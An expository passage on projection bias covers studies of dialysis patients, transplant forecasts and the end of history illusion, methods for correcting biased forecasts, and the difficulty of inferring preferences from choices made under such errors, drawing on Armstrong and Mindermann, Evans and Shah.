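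**Adaptation** explains these results if patients have got used to dialysis and healthy people do not foresee this. In a more direct test cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson found that leading healthy people to think carefully about adaptation can bring their predictions closer to patients' reports. The patients in Riis and colleagues' study seemed to make the same mistake about health. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above healthy people's average of 0.83. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been imagining the joy of recovering.

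**Different use of the scale** would also fit the table. If illness has lowered patients' standards, they may call a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Both groups could then be right, with 1.16 the correct rating for ordinary health on the patients' scale and −0.38 the correct rating for dialysis on the healthy people's scale. Riis and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot exclude this, but they doubt it because of Baron and colleagues' result with more precise scales, and because the gap also persisted on scales that people could not recalibrate.

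**Focusing on the illness** may also make healthy people too pessimistic. When asked about dialysis, they may think of the machine and the diet and forget that they would still have friends and television. If so, reminding them of other parts of life should raise their estimates, but Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried many such reminders and found that they lowered the estimates.

Memory and exaggeration account for little of the 1.08 gap between healthy people's estimate of mood on dialysis (−0.38) and patients' measured mood (0.70). If patients had been exaggerating how good they felt, their summaries of the week should have been more positive than the moods they recorded, but on average the two matched. Healthy people remembered their own week as 0.23 worse than it was. If they are equally pessimistic when they imagine dialysis, that explains about a fifth of the gap.

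Selection is harder to rule out. Only 35 percent of eligible patients agreed to take part, and happier patients may have been more likely to agree. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, and their average mood was 0.74. Patients who dropped out of the study averaged 0.69 before they left. These checks covered only people who were attending a dialysis centre and well enough to answer, so they missed anyone who had died or given up treatment. A healthy person making a forecast doesn't know whether she would be among those missed.

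Even an accurate measure of mood captures only part of a person's tastes. Riis and colleagues point out that people may also fear illness because of its effects on meaning, achievement and identity. Riis and colleagues' patients had moods close to those of healthy people, yet Sackett and Torrance's patients rated their quality of life well below perfect health. Mood and rated quality of life would therefore give different values of α, whatever weight adapted tastes deserve.

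### Patients before and after a transplant

Following the same people over time avoids comparing patients with strangers. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year, with and without a transplant. A year later, those who had received a kidney reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those still waiting reported a higher one. A similar study found the same kind of error in people being tested for HIV.

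Patients who were too hopeful, or too gloomy, would have erred in the same direction whether or not they got a kidney. Underestimating adaptation explains both errors, because people get used to good health as well as to illness. A change in standards would also explain them, if recipients begin to compare themselves with healthy people while those still waiting come to expect less. Asking patients to predict the two outcomes side by side may also have led them to exaggerate the difference.

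Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, found that patients' quality of life improved after a transplant, but by less than they had expected. The study also looked at how patients remembered their lives before the operation. A researcher without ratings made before the transplant would have to rely on those memories to work out how much had changed.

Each patient in Jepson's study made two predictions, but researchers could check only one of them. They can't simply check the other against reports from patients who had the other outcome, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *Changes in quality of life (QoL) and other patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)*, a study of patients at 18 British centres, found that people who received a kidney from a living donor were younger, had more qualifications and had more often received it before starting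 dialysis than those whose donor had died. So even among recipients, one patient's outcome may be a poor guide to what another's would have been.

### Memories of how much people have changed

Checking a ten-year forecast takes ten years, so Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, used other people's memories instead. They recruited most of their participants, aged 18 to 68, through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Some people filled in a personality questionnaire as they expected to answer it in ten years, and others as they would have answered it ten years earlier. The researchers then compared the changes that people of one age predicted with the changes that people ten years older recalled, for example 18-year-olds' forecasts with 28-year-olds' memories.

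On average, people predicted less change than people ten years older recalled. The same was true of values, such as the importance of success or security, and of preferences, such as favourite music, food and hobbies. Quoidbach and his co-authors concluded that people of all ages believe they have recently become the person they will remain.

That conclusion holds only if the memories are roughly accurate. The researchers checked them against an American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and falls as they differ more. It was 0.52 between the two American tests, 0.51 between current and recalled personality in the French sample, and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. People therefore remembered about as much change as the survey measured, but predicted less.

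The Psychologist, a British magazine, noted that the study had no data on how its own participants really changed. The American survey also used a different questionnaire. People who take a test twice give somewhat different answers even if they haven't changed, so part of the change in that survey may be noise. If so, the French participants remembered more change than really occurred.

For statistical reasons, the comparison can also make people seem to underestimate how much they will change, even when they have made no such mistake. Suppose a woman rates herself 5 for sociability and knows that in ten years she is equally likely to be a 3 or a 7. Her best single forecast is 5, which counts as predicting no change, but either way she will later correctly recall a change of 2.

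The same objection applies to preferences. If people have a 40 percent chance of changing their best friend within ten years, each of them should predict "the same", and 40 percent will later report "different". Quoidbach and colleagues collected these answers on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", then simplified them to same or different for the analysis. The standardised effect was 0.19 with the simplified answers and 0.06 with the original scale, which lets people express some doubt.

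One of their follow-up studies avoids the problem by asking 1,163 people only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". Participants could therefore predict a large change without knowing its direction. They still predicted less change than older people recalled. But in this study the researchers could compare the predictions only with memories.

In the last study, people said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 for a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. If the $80 is what today's favourite will be worth to people in ten years, they overestimate it by $49. To find α, we would also need to know what they would pay to see their current favourite next week. If it is $150, α is 49/70, or 0.7. If it is $200, α is 49/120, or about 0.41. The $80 may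 also be a poor estimate of that future value, since a band can get worse over ten years even if its fans' taste in music stays the same.

Later studies measured forecasts, memories and actual change in the same people. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, they underestimated how much their personality, values and test performance would change. They also remembered less change than had occurred, though this error was smaller. Their forecasts would therefore have looked more accurate than they were if judged against their memories.

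Noise may account for some of the underestimate, which appeared on every measure except the ten-item personality questionnaire that Quoidbach and colleagues had used. That questionnaire was more reliable than the five-item version, which did show the effect. In a separate test, people's answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.92 on the ten-item version and 0.80 on the five-item version.

Molouki and colleagues also found that people had trouble foreseeing changes for the worse. On the five-item questionnaire, with scales from 0 to 100, students whose ratings rose over the year had predicted a gain of 7.7 points and gained 13.1, which gives an α of about 0.41 under the formula. Students whose ratings fell had predicted a gain of 3.6 points and lost 12.3, which no α from 0 to 1 can produce. Sorting students by their results exaggerates the contrast, because some only seemed to decline by chance.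 Still, a correction that assumed projection bias would have raised both groups' forecasts, although half of the students needed lower ones.

Over longer periods, memory can exaggerate change. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used three waves of the American survey, about nine years apart, in which 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10. In the second wave, people rated their current lives at 7.98 on average and, from memory, their lives ten years earlier at 7.45, an improvement of 0.53. Their actual average rating in the first wave had been 7.91, so the real improvement was 0.07.

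Participants expected their satisfaction rating to reach 8.20 in another ten years, but in the third wave it was 7.94. Younger people were generally too optimistic and older people too pessimistic. Harris and Busseri found that 38 percent of individuals had predicted the right amount of change, 36 percent too little and 26 percent too much. They present this as evidence against the end of history illusion. It is weaker evidence against projection bias because, as with dialysis, people who underestimate how well they will adapt may expect their satisfaction to change more than it will.

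### Tastes that nobody will ever observe

Some future tastes are unobserved only because the time has not come. Next Thursday, when the office worker is hungry, someone can measure, though perhaps poorly, how much she values chocolate. But when a patient receives a kidney, nobody will ever observe how she would have felt a year later without one.

Random assignment can help researchers estimate group averages. If a lottery decided who got a kidney, the average rating given by those who missed out would be a good estimate of how the recipients would have felt, on average, without one. It would not show how any particular recipient would have felt, so researchers could not use it to check her forecast.

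People's choices make the gap worse, because they determine which forecasts can be checked. Suppose a man chooses between two jobs that would be equally good for him. His forecast for each job is independently either 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal probability, and he takes the one that looks better. Three times out of four, at least one forecast is too high, so he takes a job he has overestimated. On average, the job he takes is 1 point worse than he forecast, even though his forecasts have no overall bias. An assistant that saw only the jobs he took would conclude that he is an optimist. Ratings that people give in hindsight, after following an AI system's advice, are open to the same problem.

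The preferences of a fully informed person are even harder to observe. Researchers might ask what a patient would want if she fully understood both life on dialysis and life with a transplant. Nobody has that understanding, so researchers have no later choices to record and no group of people to survey.

Transplant recipients who were once on dialysis come closest to being fully informed patients. They have lived with both treatments, as Mill's test of the better option requires. But they judge dialysis from memory, after getting used to life with a transplant, and they know only their own experience of each treatment. A system could instead simulate a fully informed patient, but its designers would have to build the simulation from reports like theirs and would have no actual fully informed patient to compare it with.

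## Correcting a prediction, with and without an estimate of the bias

Nobody can consult a fully informed patient, but someone who misjudges tonight's appetite needs a much smaller correction. An assistant that knows her prediction, her current taste and her α can calculate her true future taste by rearranging the formula for simple projection bias:

ũ(c,s|s') = (1 − α) u(c,s) + α u(c,s')

Subtracting αu(c,s') from both sides and dividing by 1 − α gives

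u(c,s) = [ũ(c,s|s') − α u(c,s')] / (1 − α)

The woman in the burger example is full. She values a burger at $1 now and predicts that she will value one at $2 tonight. With an α of 0.75, the corrected value is (2 − 0.75) / 0.25 = $5, which is what the burger will really be worth to her.

The correction multiplies the change she predicts by 1/(1 − α). She predicts a rise of $1, which is a quarter of the true rise, so the multiplier is 4. If α were 1, her prediction would match her current taste, and nobody could recover her future taste from it.

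### How errors grow

The corrected value depends heavily on α, especially when α is large:

| Assumed α | Multiplier | Corrected value of tonight's burger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.67 | $2.67 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | $3.50 |
| 0.75 (the truth) | 4 | $5.00 |
| 0.85 | 6.67 | $7.67 |
| 0.90 | 10 | $11.00 |

The correction also magnifies errors in her answers. If she says $2.25 when she means $2, the corrected value rises by a dollar, from $5 to $6. An error in her current taste shifts the corrected value by three times as much in the opposite direction, so recording that taste as $1.20 instead of $1 lowers the corrected value to $4.40. But if she overstates both answers by 20 cents, the result is only 20 cents too high. Asking for both values at the same sitting and on the same scale is therefore safer, so that a habit of answering high or low affects them equally.

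Correcting a prediction can make it less accurate if it contains random error. Her uncorrected prediction is $3 too low. Correcting it with the right α reduces the average squared error only if the random part of her answer has a standard deviation below about 77 cents. If the true change in her taste were 40 cents instead of $4, a standard deviation of 8 cents would be enough for the correction to increase the average squared error.

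### One average for different people

Suppose three women value a burger at $1 now, and each will value it at $5 tonight. Their α values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. An assistant that has only the average α uses 0.4 to correct all three predictions. The last column shows a more cautious correction that uses 0.2.

| Her own α | Her prediction | Corrected with 0.4 | Corrected with 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $4.60 | $7.00 | $5.50 |
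| 0.4 | $3.40 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.7 | $2.20 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| Average error | $1.60 | $1.33 | $1.33 |

Using the population average reduces the average error but raises the best forecaster's error from 40 cents to $2. In this example, the cautious correction reduces the average error just as much and raises her error by only 10 cents.

A correction that assumes a value a improves someone's forecast only if her α is greater than a/(2 − a). With a at 0.4, it worsens the forecasts of everyone whose α is below 0.25. If a is too low, the corrected forecast is still short of the truth but closer than before, whereas if a is too high, the correction can overshoot by more than the original error. A designer who is unsure of α should therefore choose a low value for a.

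Some people may need no correction, or one in the opposite direction. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) followed people with new disabilities, who expected their well-being to improve significantly but reported little improvement. Suppose one of them rates her life at 5 out of 10, predicts 7 and reaches 5.5. Correcting her forecast with an α of 0.4 would raise it to 8.3 and nearly double her error.

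*Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* tentatively concludes that patients with spinal cord injuries who were still in rehabilitation foresaw their adaptation accurately. This conclusion is based on what patients said they would trade for better health. Their answers on a simple rating scale seemed less reliable, because they may have changed how they used the scale. An α estimated from healthy people's forecasts of disability would be a poor guide to either group.

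### Tempering the correction

A designer can limit a correction by using a prior, which is a judgement, made before the person answers, of how likely each value is. Suppose hungry people like the woman in the burger example value a burger at $4 on average, with a standard deviation of $1. If her stated prediction has a random error of about 25 cents, correcting it to $5 raises that error to about $1. The $4 average and the $5 corrected value are then equally reliable, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at $4.50. If her random error were 50 cents, the corrected value would get only a fifth of the weight, and the best estimate would be $4.20.

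Uncertainty about α also requires a prior over tastes. If 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85 are equally likely, the average of the three corrected values is $5.39. This is more than the $5 implied by the middle one, because large values of α raise the answer more than small values lower it. If every α from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the average would be infinite. Knowing what people pay for burgers prevents this. If that knowledge makes $3.50 six times as likely as $7.67, and $5 three times as likely as $7.67, the average of the three corrected values falls to $4.37.

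The prior has to come from people who were hungry when they valued their burgers, because a prior built from the forecasts of full people would bring projection bias back into the estimate.

### Asking in the state where she will use the option

Someone whose current state matches her future one predicts her tastes correctly whatever her α. An assistant can therefore find out which snack she will want next Thursday at half past four by asking her at the same time this Thursday, when she is hungry but the snack is still too far off to be an immediate temptation.

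A near match also helps, because the error is α times the remaining difference between her current and future tastes. If a burger is worth $4 to her when the assistant asks and $5 when she will eat it, an α of 0.75 makes her prediction 75 cents too low. Her prediction when she was full was $3 too low.

A second guess can be less accurate than the first. In the counting experiment, people's guesses about fresh workers were accurate at first but got worse once the guessers were tired. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch recommend putting forecasters in a state similar to that of the people they are forecasting. They cite Thomas and colleagues, who found that organisations planning a programme can learn a lot by asking its intended local recipients to forecast its effects.

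For slow changes, such as ageing or getting used to dialysis, an assistant has to rely on other methods.

### Averaging over days

Sometimes the future will be a mixture of states. The owner of a tent will use it on days when she feels like camping and on days when she doesn't. Let M be her average true taste for it over those days. In any current state s', she predicts an average of (1 − α)M + αu(c,s'). Suppose an assistant asks her on many days, and her states on those days have the same distribution as her states in the future. The average of u(c,s') is then also M, so

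average prediction = (1 − α)M + α × average of u(c,s')
= (1 − α)M + αM = M

Averaging the tent buyer's predictions from a fine day and a dull day cancels the bias without an estimate of α. In the earlier example, she thinks on a fine day that the tent is worth 120 in total, and on a dull day that it is worth 80. The average is 100, below the price of 110, so she should not buy it.

The assistant has to average her answers before anyone decides, because a shopper who visits repeatedly and buys as soon as the tent seems worth the price is acting on her highest valuation rather than her average one. A few days of answers may not be enough. If her daily liking has a standard deviation of 0.5 and her mood each day is independent of her mood on other days, the error in the total is typically 20 after one day, 10 after four and 5 after sixteen.

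The proof also requires α to be the same every day. If it were 0.6 on fine days and 0.2 on dull ones, she would value the tent at 130 and 90. The average would be 110, so a tent she should not buy would seem to be worth exactly its price.

Averaging fails when tastes drift in one direction. If her average taste is M now and will be N over the period of use, the average prediction is

(1 − α)N + αM = N + α(M − N)

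The assistant cannot remove the error α(M − N) by asking on more days. In the version of Loewenstein and colleagues' tent example where the novelty wears off, averaging over fine and dull days removes the swings of 20 in either direction but leaves the buyer's valuation about 15 too high.

The same is true of ageing and adaptation. If doctors ask a healthy woman about dialysis on a hundred different days, she is unused to dialysis on every one of them. Averaging her answers removes the effect of passing moods, but the average prediction is still far too pessimistic.

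### Prompting people to think about adaptation

Another approach is to help people make better forecasts themselves. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) led healthy people to think about adaptation by asking them to recall an upsetting event from their past and consider how their feelings about it had changed. People who did this gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia.

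Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tested a similar exercise on 359 people. They asked participants to weigh programmes that would save the lives of people with paraplegia against programmes that would save healthy people. Some participants considered patients who already had paraplegia, and others considered patients who would develop it. The exercise raised the value participants placed on saving both kinds of patient, and brought the two values to within 2 percent of each other. This suggests that without the exercise, people were thinking mainly about the shock of becoming paralysed rather than the years afterwards.

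In a larger experiment, an adaptation exercise had no such effect on people's answers. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008), in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, asked 1,117 Americans to value four chronic illnesses, some after the exercise and some without it. This time participants had to say what they would give up for good health, either by choosing between more years of illness and fewer years of health or by choosing how great a risk of death they would accept for a cure. Damschroder and her co-authors speculate that thinking about adaptation changes how people expect an illness to feel, but not how much they would sacrifice to avoid it. If they are right, an assistant could correct a patient's forecast of her mood without changing her choice of treatment.

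Hearing from patients may work better than thinking about one's own past. In *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, McTaggart-Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010) interviewed 200 people in two South Yorkshire towns about mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis. Participants listened to three recordings of patients describing how they had adapted, and discussed each with the interviewer. Participants valued each state by choosing between 25 years in it and a shorter time in full health. Someone who finds 25 years in a state as good as 10 healthy years gives that state a value of 10/25, or 0.4. After hearing the recordings, participants raised their values for most states. Younger and healthier people were more likely to raise theirs.

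*The Impact of Disease Adaptation on General Population Values* (McTaggart-Cowan, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009) reports figures for 156 participants in a study of the same design. The average value for severe arthritis rose from 0.24 before the recordings to 0.43 afterwards. Another group, who heard the recordings before valuing anything, gave an average first value of 0.33. The two groups' first answers therefore differed by 0.09, about half the rise of 0.19 within the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some people may have raised their second answer because they thought the interviewer expected it.

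In the sample of 200, McTaggart-Cowan and her co-authors checked for this by comparing the second answers of people who had first valued the states before hearing the recordings with the first answers of people who had already heard them. They found no significant difference and concluded that the interviewer had not influenced the results. But answers varied so much between people that the comparison could easily have missed a difference of 0.1.

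A higher value is also not necessarily more accurate. All three recordings featured patients who had adapted, and the exercise encouraged everyone to be more optimistic, including anyone whose forecast was already right. The same exercise could have harmed the newly disabled people in Peeters and colleagues' study, who expected too much improvement.

Knowing someone in the situation being predicted might teach people about adaptation without steering them towards a particular answer. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Cohn, who asked people how often lottery winners and people with paraplegia were in a good or bad mood, either a month or a year after the event. Those who knew nobody in that situation gave nearly the same answer for both times. Those who knew someone expected substantial adaptation. But Cohn did not assign people to these groups at random, so the groups may also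 have differed in other ways.

Reminding people of the rest of their lives helps correct their predictions about some events but not others. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that football fans expected a win or a loss to affect their happiness less after they had thought carefully about the other things that would demand their attention. When Ubel and his colleagues reminded people about the rest of life with a disability, the reminders had the opposite effect. A football result leaves the other parts of a fan's week unchanged, while someone picturing paraplegia may think of all the other parts of life it would make harder. An assistant would have to test such reminders for each kind of decision.

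### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period lets a person reconsider in a different state. Loewenstein and colleagues argue for it from their model without measuring its effect, but the tent example shows how it could work. At a price of 110, the buyer had an 88 percent chance of making a mistaken purchase over twenty visits to the shop. If she must confirm every purchase on a later day, when her mood is independent of her mood in the shop, she buys only if the tent seems worth the price on both days, and the chance falls to 18 percent. The rule does little harm when she ought to buy. At a price of 90, the chance that she still has no tent after two attempts rises from 1 percent to about 4 percent.

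A right to cancel is weaker than a duty to confirm, because people put off cancelling. If she cancels only half the times she wants to, she has a 68 percent chance of ending up with the unwanted tent. The waiting time also has to outlast the state. Three days may be enough for a passing mood in a shop, but not for a cold spell or the enthusiasm of someone who has just taken up exercise.

It also matters whether she has the product while she reconsiders. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, owners exaggerate how long they would miss something they gave up. Suppose a mug gives its owner $1 of enjoyment in each of two periods, and parting with it causes a feeling of loss worth $2 that lasts only through the first. She should give it up for anything over $4. With an α of 0.5, she expects half of the feeling to last into the second period, so she demands $5. She would turn down a $4.50 refund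 even though it would leave her better off. Cancelling before delivery avoids this problem.

### Buying in small units

Buying a little at a time also leaves a person free to change her mind. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study by DellaVigna and Malmendier of three health clubs in New England. Members who chose a flat monthly fee paid $17 per visit, although they could have bought visits for $10 each. DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute this to people overestimating their self-control, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that new members may also expect their initial enthusiasm to last. On either explanation, someone who paid by the visit would have lost less when her enthusiasm faded.

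Some people may simply like flat fees. Loewenstein and colleagues mention that about 65 percent of telephone customers on a flat rate would have saved money by paying per call, while only 10 percent of those paying per call would have saved with a flat rate. They do not think projection bias or present bias plausibly explains that difference, so these biases may not fully explain the gym members' overspending either.

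Keeping a choice open may make it harder for people to adapt to the outcome. In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, but those with reversible ones did not. The researchers had predicted this, but patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which may have differed in other ways. If the possibility of reversal does delay adaptation, an assistant that keeps every decision open could prevent people from coming to like what they chose.

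### Choosing a method

An assistant doesn't always need to know α exactly. The woman who predicts that tonight's burger will be worth $2 should pay $3 for it if her α is above 0.5, since the corrected value is then more than $3. She should buy it whether α is 0.6 or 0.85. At a price of $6, the threshold would be 0.8, so those two values would lead to different choices. If every plausible α leads to the same choice, the assistant can make that choice. If not, it has to weigh how bad a mistake would be against the trouble of asking again or waiting.

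| Decision | If it goes wrong | What is known about α | Best approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next week's snack | Little is lost, and there is another order the week after | Rough estimates for hunger | Ask at the hour when she will eat it, or make a small correction |
| A tent or a convertible | The loss lasts for years, and resale is costly | Rough estimates for similar purchases | Ask on several days, average the answers, and allow cancellation before delivery |
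| A gym membership | She pays for visits she doesn't make | Little, and poor self-control may matter more | Pay by the visit until her habits settle |
| A permanent operation | The loss is large and irreversible | Very little for any one patient | Let her hear from varied patients, and wait if waiting is medically safe |

If the person will soon be in the right state, asking her again then is usually better than correcting her prediction, because her answer replaces an assumption about α. A correction is most useful for small, frequent decisions, since the assistant can observe many outcomes and adjust the multiplier. For a large, irreversible decision, the assistant might do better to show her how the result changes with α than to give her a single corrected figure.

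Living wills are harder to correct, because the person may be unable to say what she wants by the time the document applies. Her doctors can ask her again as an illness progresses, and each answer comes from a state closer to the one the document covers. If she loses consciousness suddenly, they have only what she wrote while healthy. A correction would then depend on an α that nobody has measured for her and a guess about how much she valued each treatment at the time.

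## Learning values from people who mispredict their tastes

An assistant that learns from behaviour must infer what someone values from a record of what she bought and refused. It seldom has a stated forecast of her future tastes to correct.

### Reading the tent buyer's choices as accurate forecasts

The tent in the earlier example lasts 100 days and is really worth 100 to its buyer. With an α of 0.4, she values it at 120 on a fine day and 80 on a dull one.

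Suppose a learning system assumes that a shopper accurately forecasts her future tastes. On a fine day she buys a tent for 115, and the system infers that a tent is worth at least 115 to her. On a dull day she refuses one at 85, and the system infers that it is worth at most 85. Both inferences are wrong, and no single value fits both choices.

The usual remedy is to assume that people make random mistakes. In the standard model, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, a person tends to pick the better option, and does so more reliably when the difference is large:

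probability of buying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V − P)))

V is the tent's value to her, P is its price, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Given her choices at many prices, half of them on fine days and half on dull ones, the system would estimate V at about 100 and treat her swings of 20 in either direction as noise. That estimate is right, but she isn't choosing at random, because anyone who knew her mood could predict every purchase.

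The estimate is right only because the data contain as many dull days as fine ones, and people may well shop for tents mostly in good weather. If three quarters of her visits are on fine days, her apparent valuations average 110. Using only sales records would push the estimate higher still, because they leave out the days when she refused to buy.

Giving the system weather data does not solve the problem. It would learn that she will pay up to 120 in sunshine and 80 under cloud, and it would predict her purchases better. But if it still assumed that her forecasts of her own tastes were accurate, it would recommend tents on sunny days, when she overvalues them.

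### A learner that includes α

The system can allow for projection bias by replacing V with the value she predicts:

probability of buying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(D[(1 − α)m + αm1] − P)))

As before, D is the tent's life in days, m is her average liking for a day's use, and m1 is her liking today. The system then fits m, α and β to her choices.

Fine-day choices are not enough. They show that she will pay up to 120 when her liking is 1.5, but all these combinations lead to that limit:

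| α | Average value of a day's use | True value of the tent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 1.125 | 112.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Her choices on dull days narrow this down to one row. When her liking falls from 1.5 to 0.5, her limit falls from 120 to 80. The limit would have stayed the same if her α were 0, and fallen by 100 if it were 1. The fall of 40 means α is 0.4, so the tent is worth 100.

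This calculation requires knowing how much she would like a day's use on each of the two days, which purchases don't reveal. Limits of 120 and 80 fit an α of 0.4 and a liking that varies by 0.5 either side of its average just as well as they fit an α of 0.8 and a variation of 0.25. Rentals could supply the missing information, because the amount she would pay to rent a tent for the afternoon depends on how much she would enjoy it that afternoon, which takes little forecasting.

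A system that estimates α from choices therefore needs several kinds of data:

| Data | What the system can't do without them |
|---|---|
| Her state when she chose | Tell projection bias from random mistakes |
| The state in which she will use the option | Tell a biased forecast from an accurate one for a different occasion |
| Choices for the same later occasion, made in different states | Tell a high α from a low true value |
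| Choices with immediate effect, made in those same states | Tell a high α from a large change in taste |
| Choices at several delays | Tell projection bias from present bias |

### Why choices alone cannot separate goals from errors

Even a complete set of such data would leave a deeper ambiguity. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases she has. An observer sees only her actions.

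They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof is short. Whatever she is supposed to want, one can imagine a planner that ignores it and always produces the actions she in fact takes. All of these explanations therefore predict the tent buyer's choices equally well:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A tent, if it costs less than 100 | With projection bias and an α of 0.4 |
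| To do exactly what she does, such as buying on fine days | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores her wants |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | By always picking what she wants least |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, does not help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the last three in the table do little else, so they are close to the shortest possible.

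The sensible explanation also has to specify how large her errors are in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, but this is a conjecture. They prove that reversing both what she wants and how well she pursues it barely changes the length, so "she wants tents and pursues them fairly well" is about as simple as "she wants to avoid tents and is fairly bad at it". Both claims assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

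A learner therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake that cannot be learned from observation. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Comparing choices made in two states also relies on an assumption. The method treats the difference between the buyer's fine-day and dull-day limits as an error because she will use the tent on the same later days in either case. But she might simply enjoy buying tents in the sun, in which case her α could be 0. Similarly, researchers who estimate α from the snack experiment have to assume that hunger does not make people care less about eating well next week. That assumption is reasonable, but the data did not establish it.

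Evidence about how a person decides can help distinguish her preferences from her mistakes. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She would call in either case. If we could read her decision procedure and knew what its parts stood for, we could see whether she judged her chances from the cards or from his manner. Asking the tent buyer what she had in mind would be a crude version of this. If she had pictured herself camping in weather like today's, projection bias would be a better explanation than a love of shopping.

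### Writing known errors into the model

Before that result, Evans and colleagues had supplied the assumptions by hand. Their simulated people walk across a small grid of streets to get lunch. Each restaurant gives an immediate reward and a delayed one, and a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. A "naive" walker takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

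Given a route, the learner calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise. In one test, a walker ate doughnuts on two days and took the long route to the café on a third. The learner calculated a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the café, because someone who liked doughnuts more had little reason to make the detour. A learner that did not model impatience inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

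Evans and his co-authors checked such inferences against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three routes, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café, which is consistent with an even split given the margin of error of 7 percentage points. In another experiment, people saw a single route and knew nothing else about the walker. They explained the route by mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation, and the learner ranked the explanations similarly.

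Human judges would be a poor standard for a learner that had to detect projection bias, because they would project their own state onto others, as the fresh workers did when they guessed about tired ones in the counting experiment. Judges who had all just eaten might agree about a hungry person's tastes and all be wrong.

The naive walker mispredicts its own choices but not how much it will enjoy the food. A learner that models only this error would explain every switch from an apple to chocolate as temptation, even when the worker had underestimated her hunger. Evans and colleagues write each walker as a short program, which could be extended so that the part that predicts future rewards uses the weighted average of current and future tastes. The learner would then also have to track the walker's hunger along the way.

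An analyst can easily mistake projection for a difference in the weight people give to the future. For an experiment in *Times Are Changing*, Zhang (2021) asked 430 online workers for the lowest wage at which they would do one extra task, either later the same day or two days later. Some answered after the first of ten compulsory tasks and others after the ninth. Everyone had a rest before the extra task, so their tiredness when they answered should not have mattered, but tired people asked for more, whichever day the work was for. An analyst who assumed their forecasts were accurate, and used the wages they asked for to estimate how much weight they gave to events two days away, would get answers up to 44 percent apart depending on when they were asked.

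The difference also should not be attributed entirely to α. By the second session, everyone had done all ten tasks and knew how tiring they were, and tired people no longer asked for more than fresh ones. Zhang concludes that most of the effect came from inexperience. An assistant watching a new user might therefore see a large bias that disappears within days. But people mispredict the effects of hunger even after a lifetime of experience.

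In a more exploratory part of the study, a survey measure of projection helped predict who had taken a COVID-19 vaccine, while measures of patience did not. Measures of patience helped predict saving, while the projection measure did not. A correction that works for one kind of decision may therefore not work for another.

### Learning the errors from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's errors instead of listing possible ones in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the goals that would make the network act as the person did. The people were simulated. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type had a version with random noise and one without.

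Because of the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues made two kinds of assumption. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then either gave the learner the person's goals for some tasks or started it from a network that planned almost perfectly. They scored a learner by working out the best plan for the goals it had inferred and measuring the fraction of the maximum possible reward that this plan would earn the person.

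| Learner | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes random mistakes only | 79.7% |
| Learns errors from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learns goals and errors together, starting from near-perfect planning | 85.0% or 86.4%, depending on the training procedure |
| Learns goals and errors together from scratch | −3.9% or 2.6%, depending on the training procedure |

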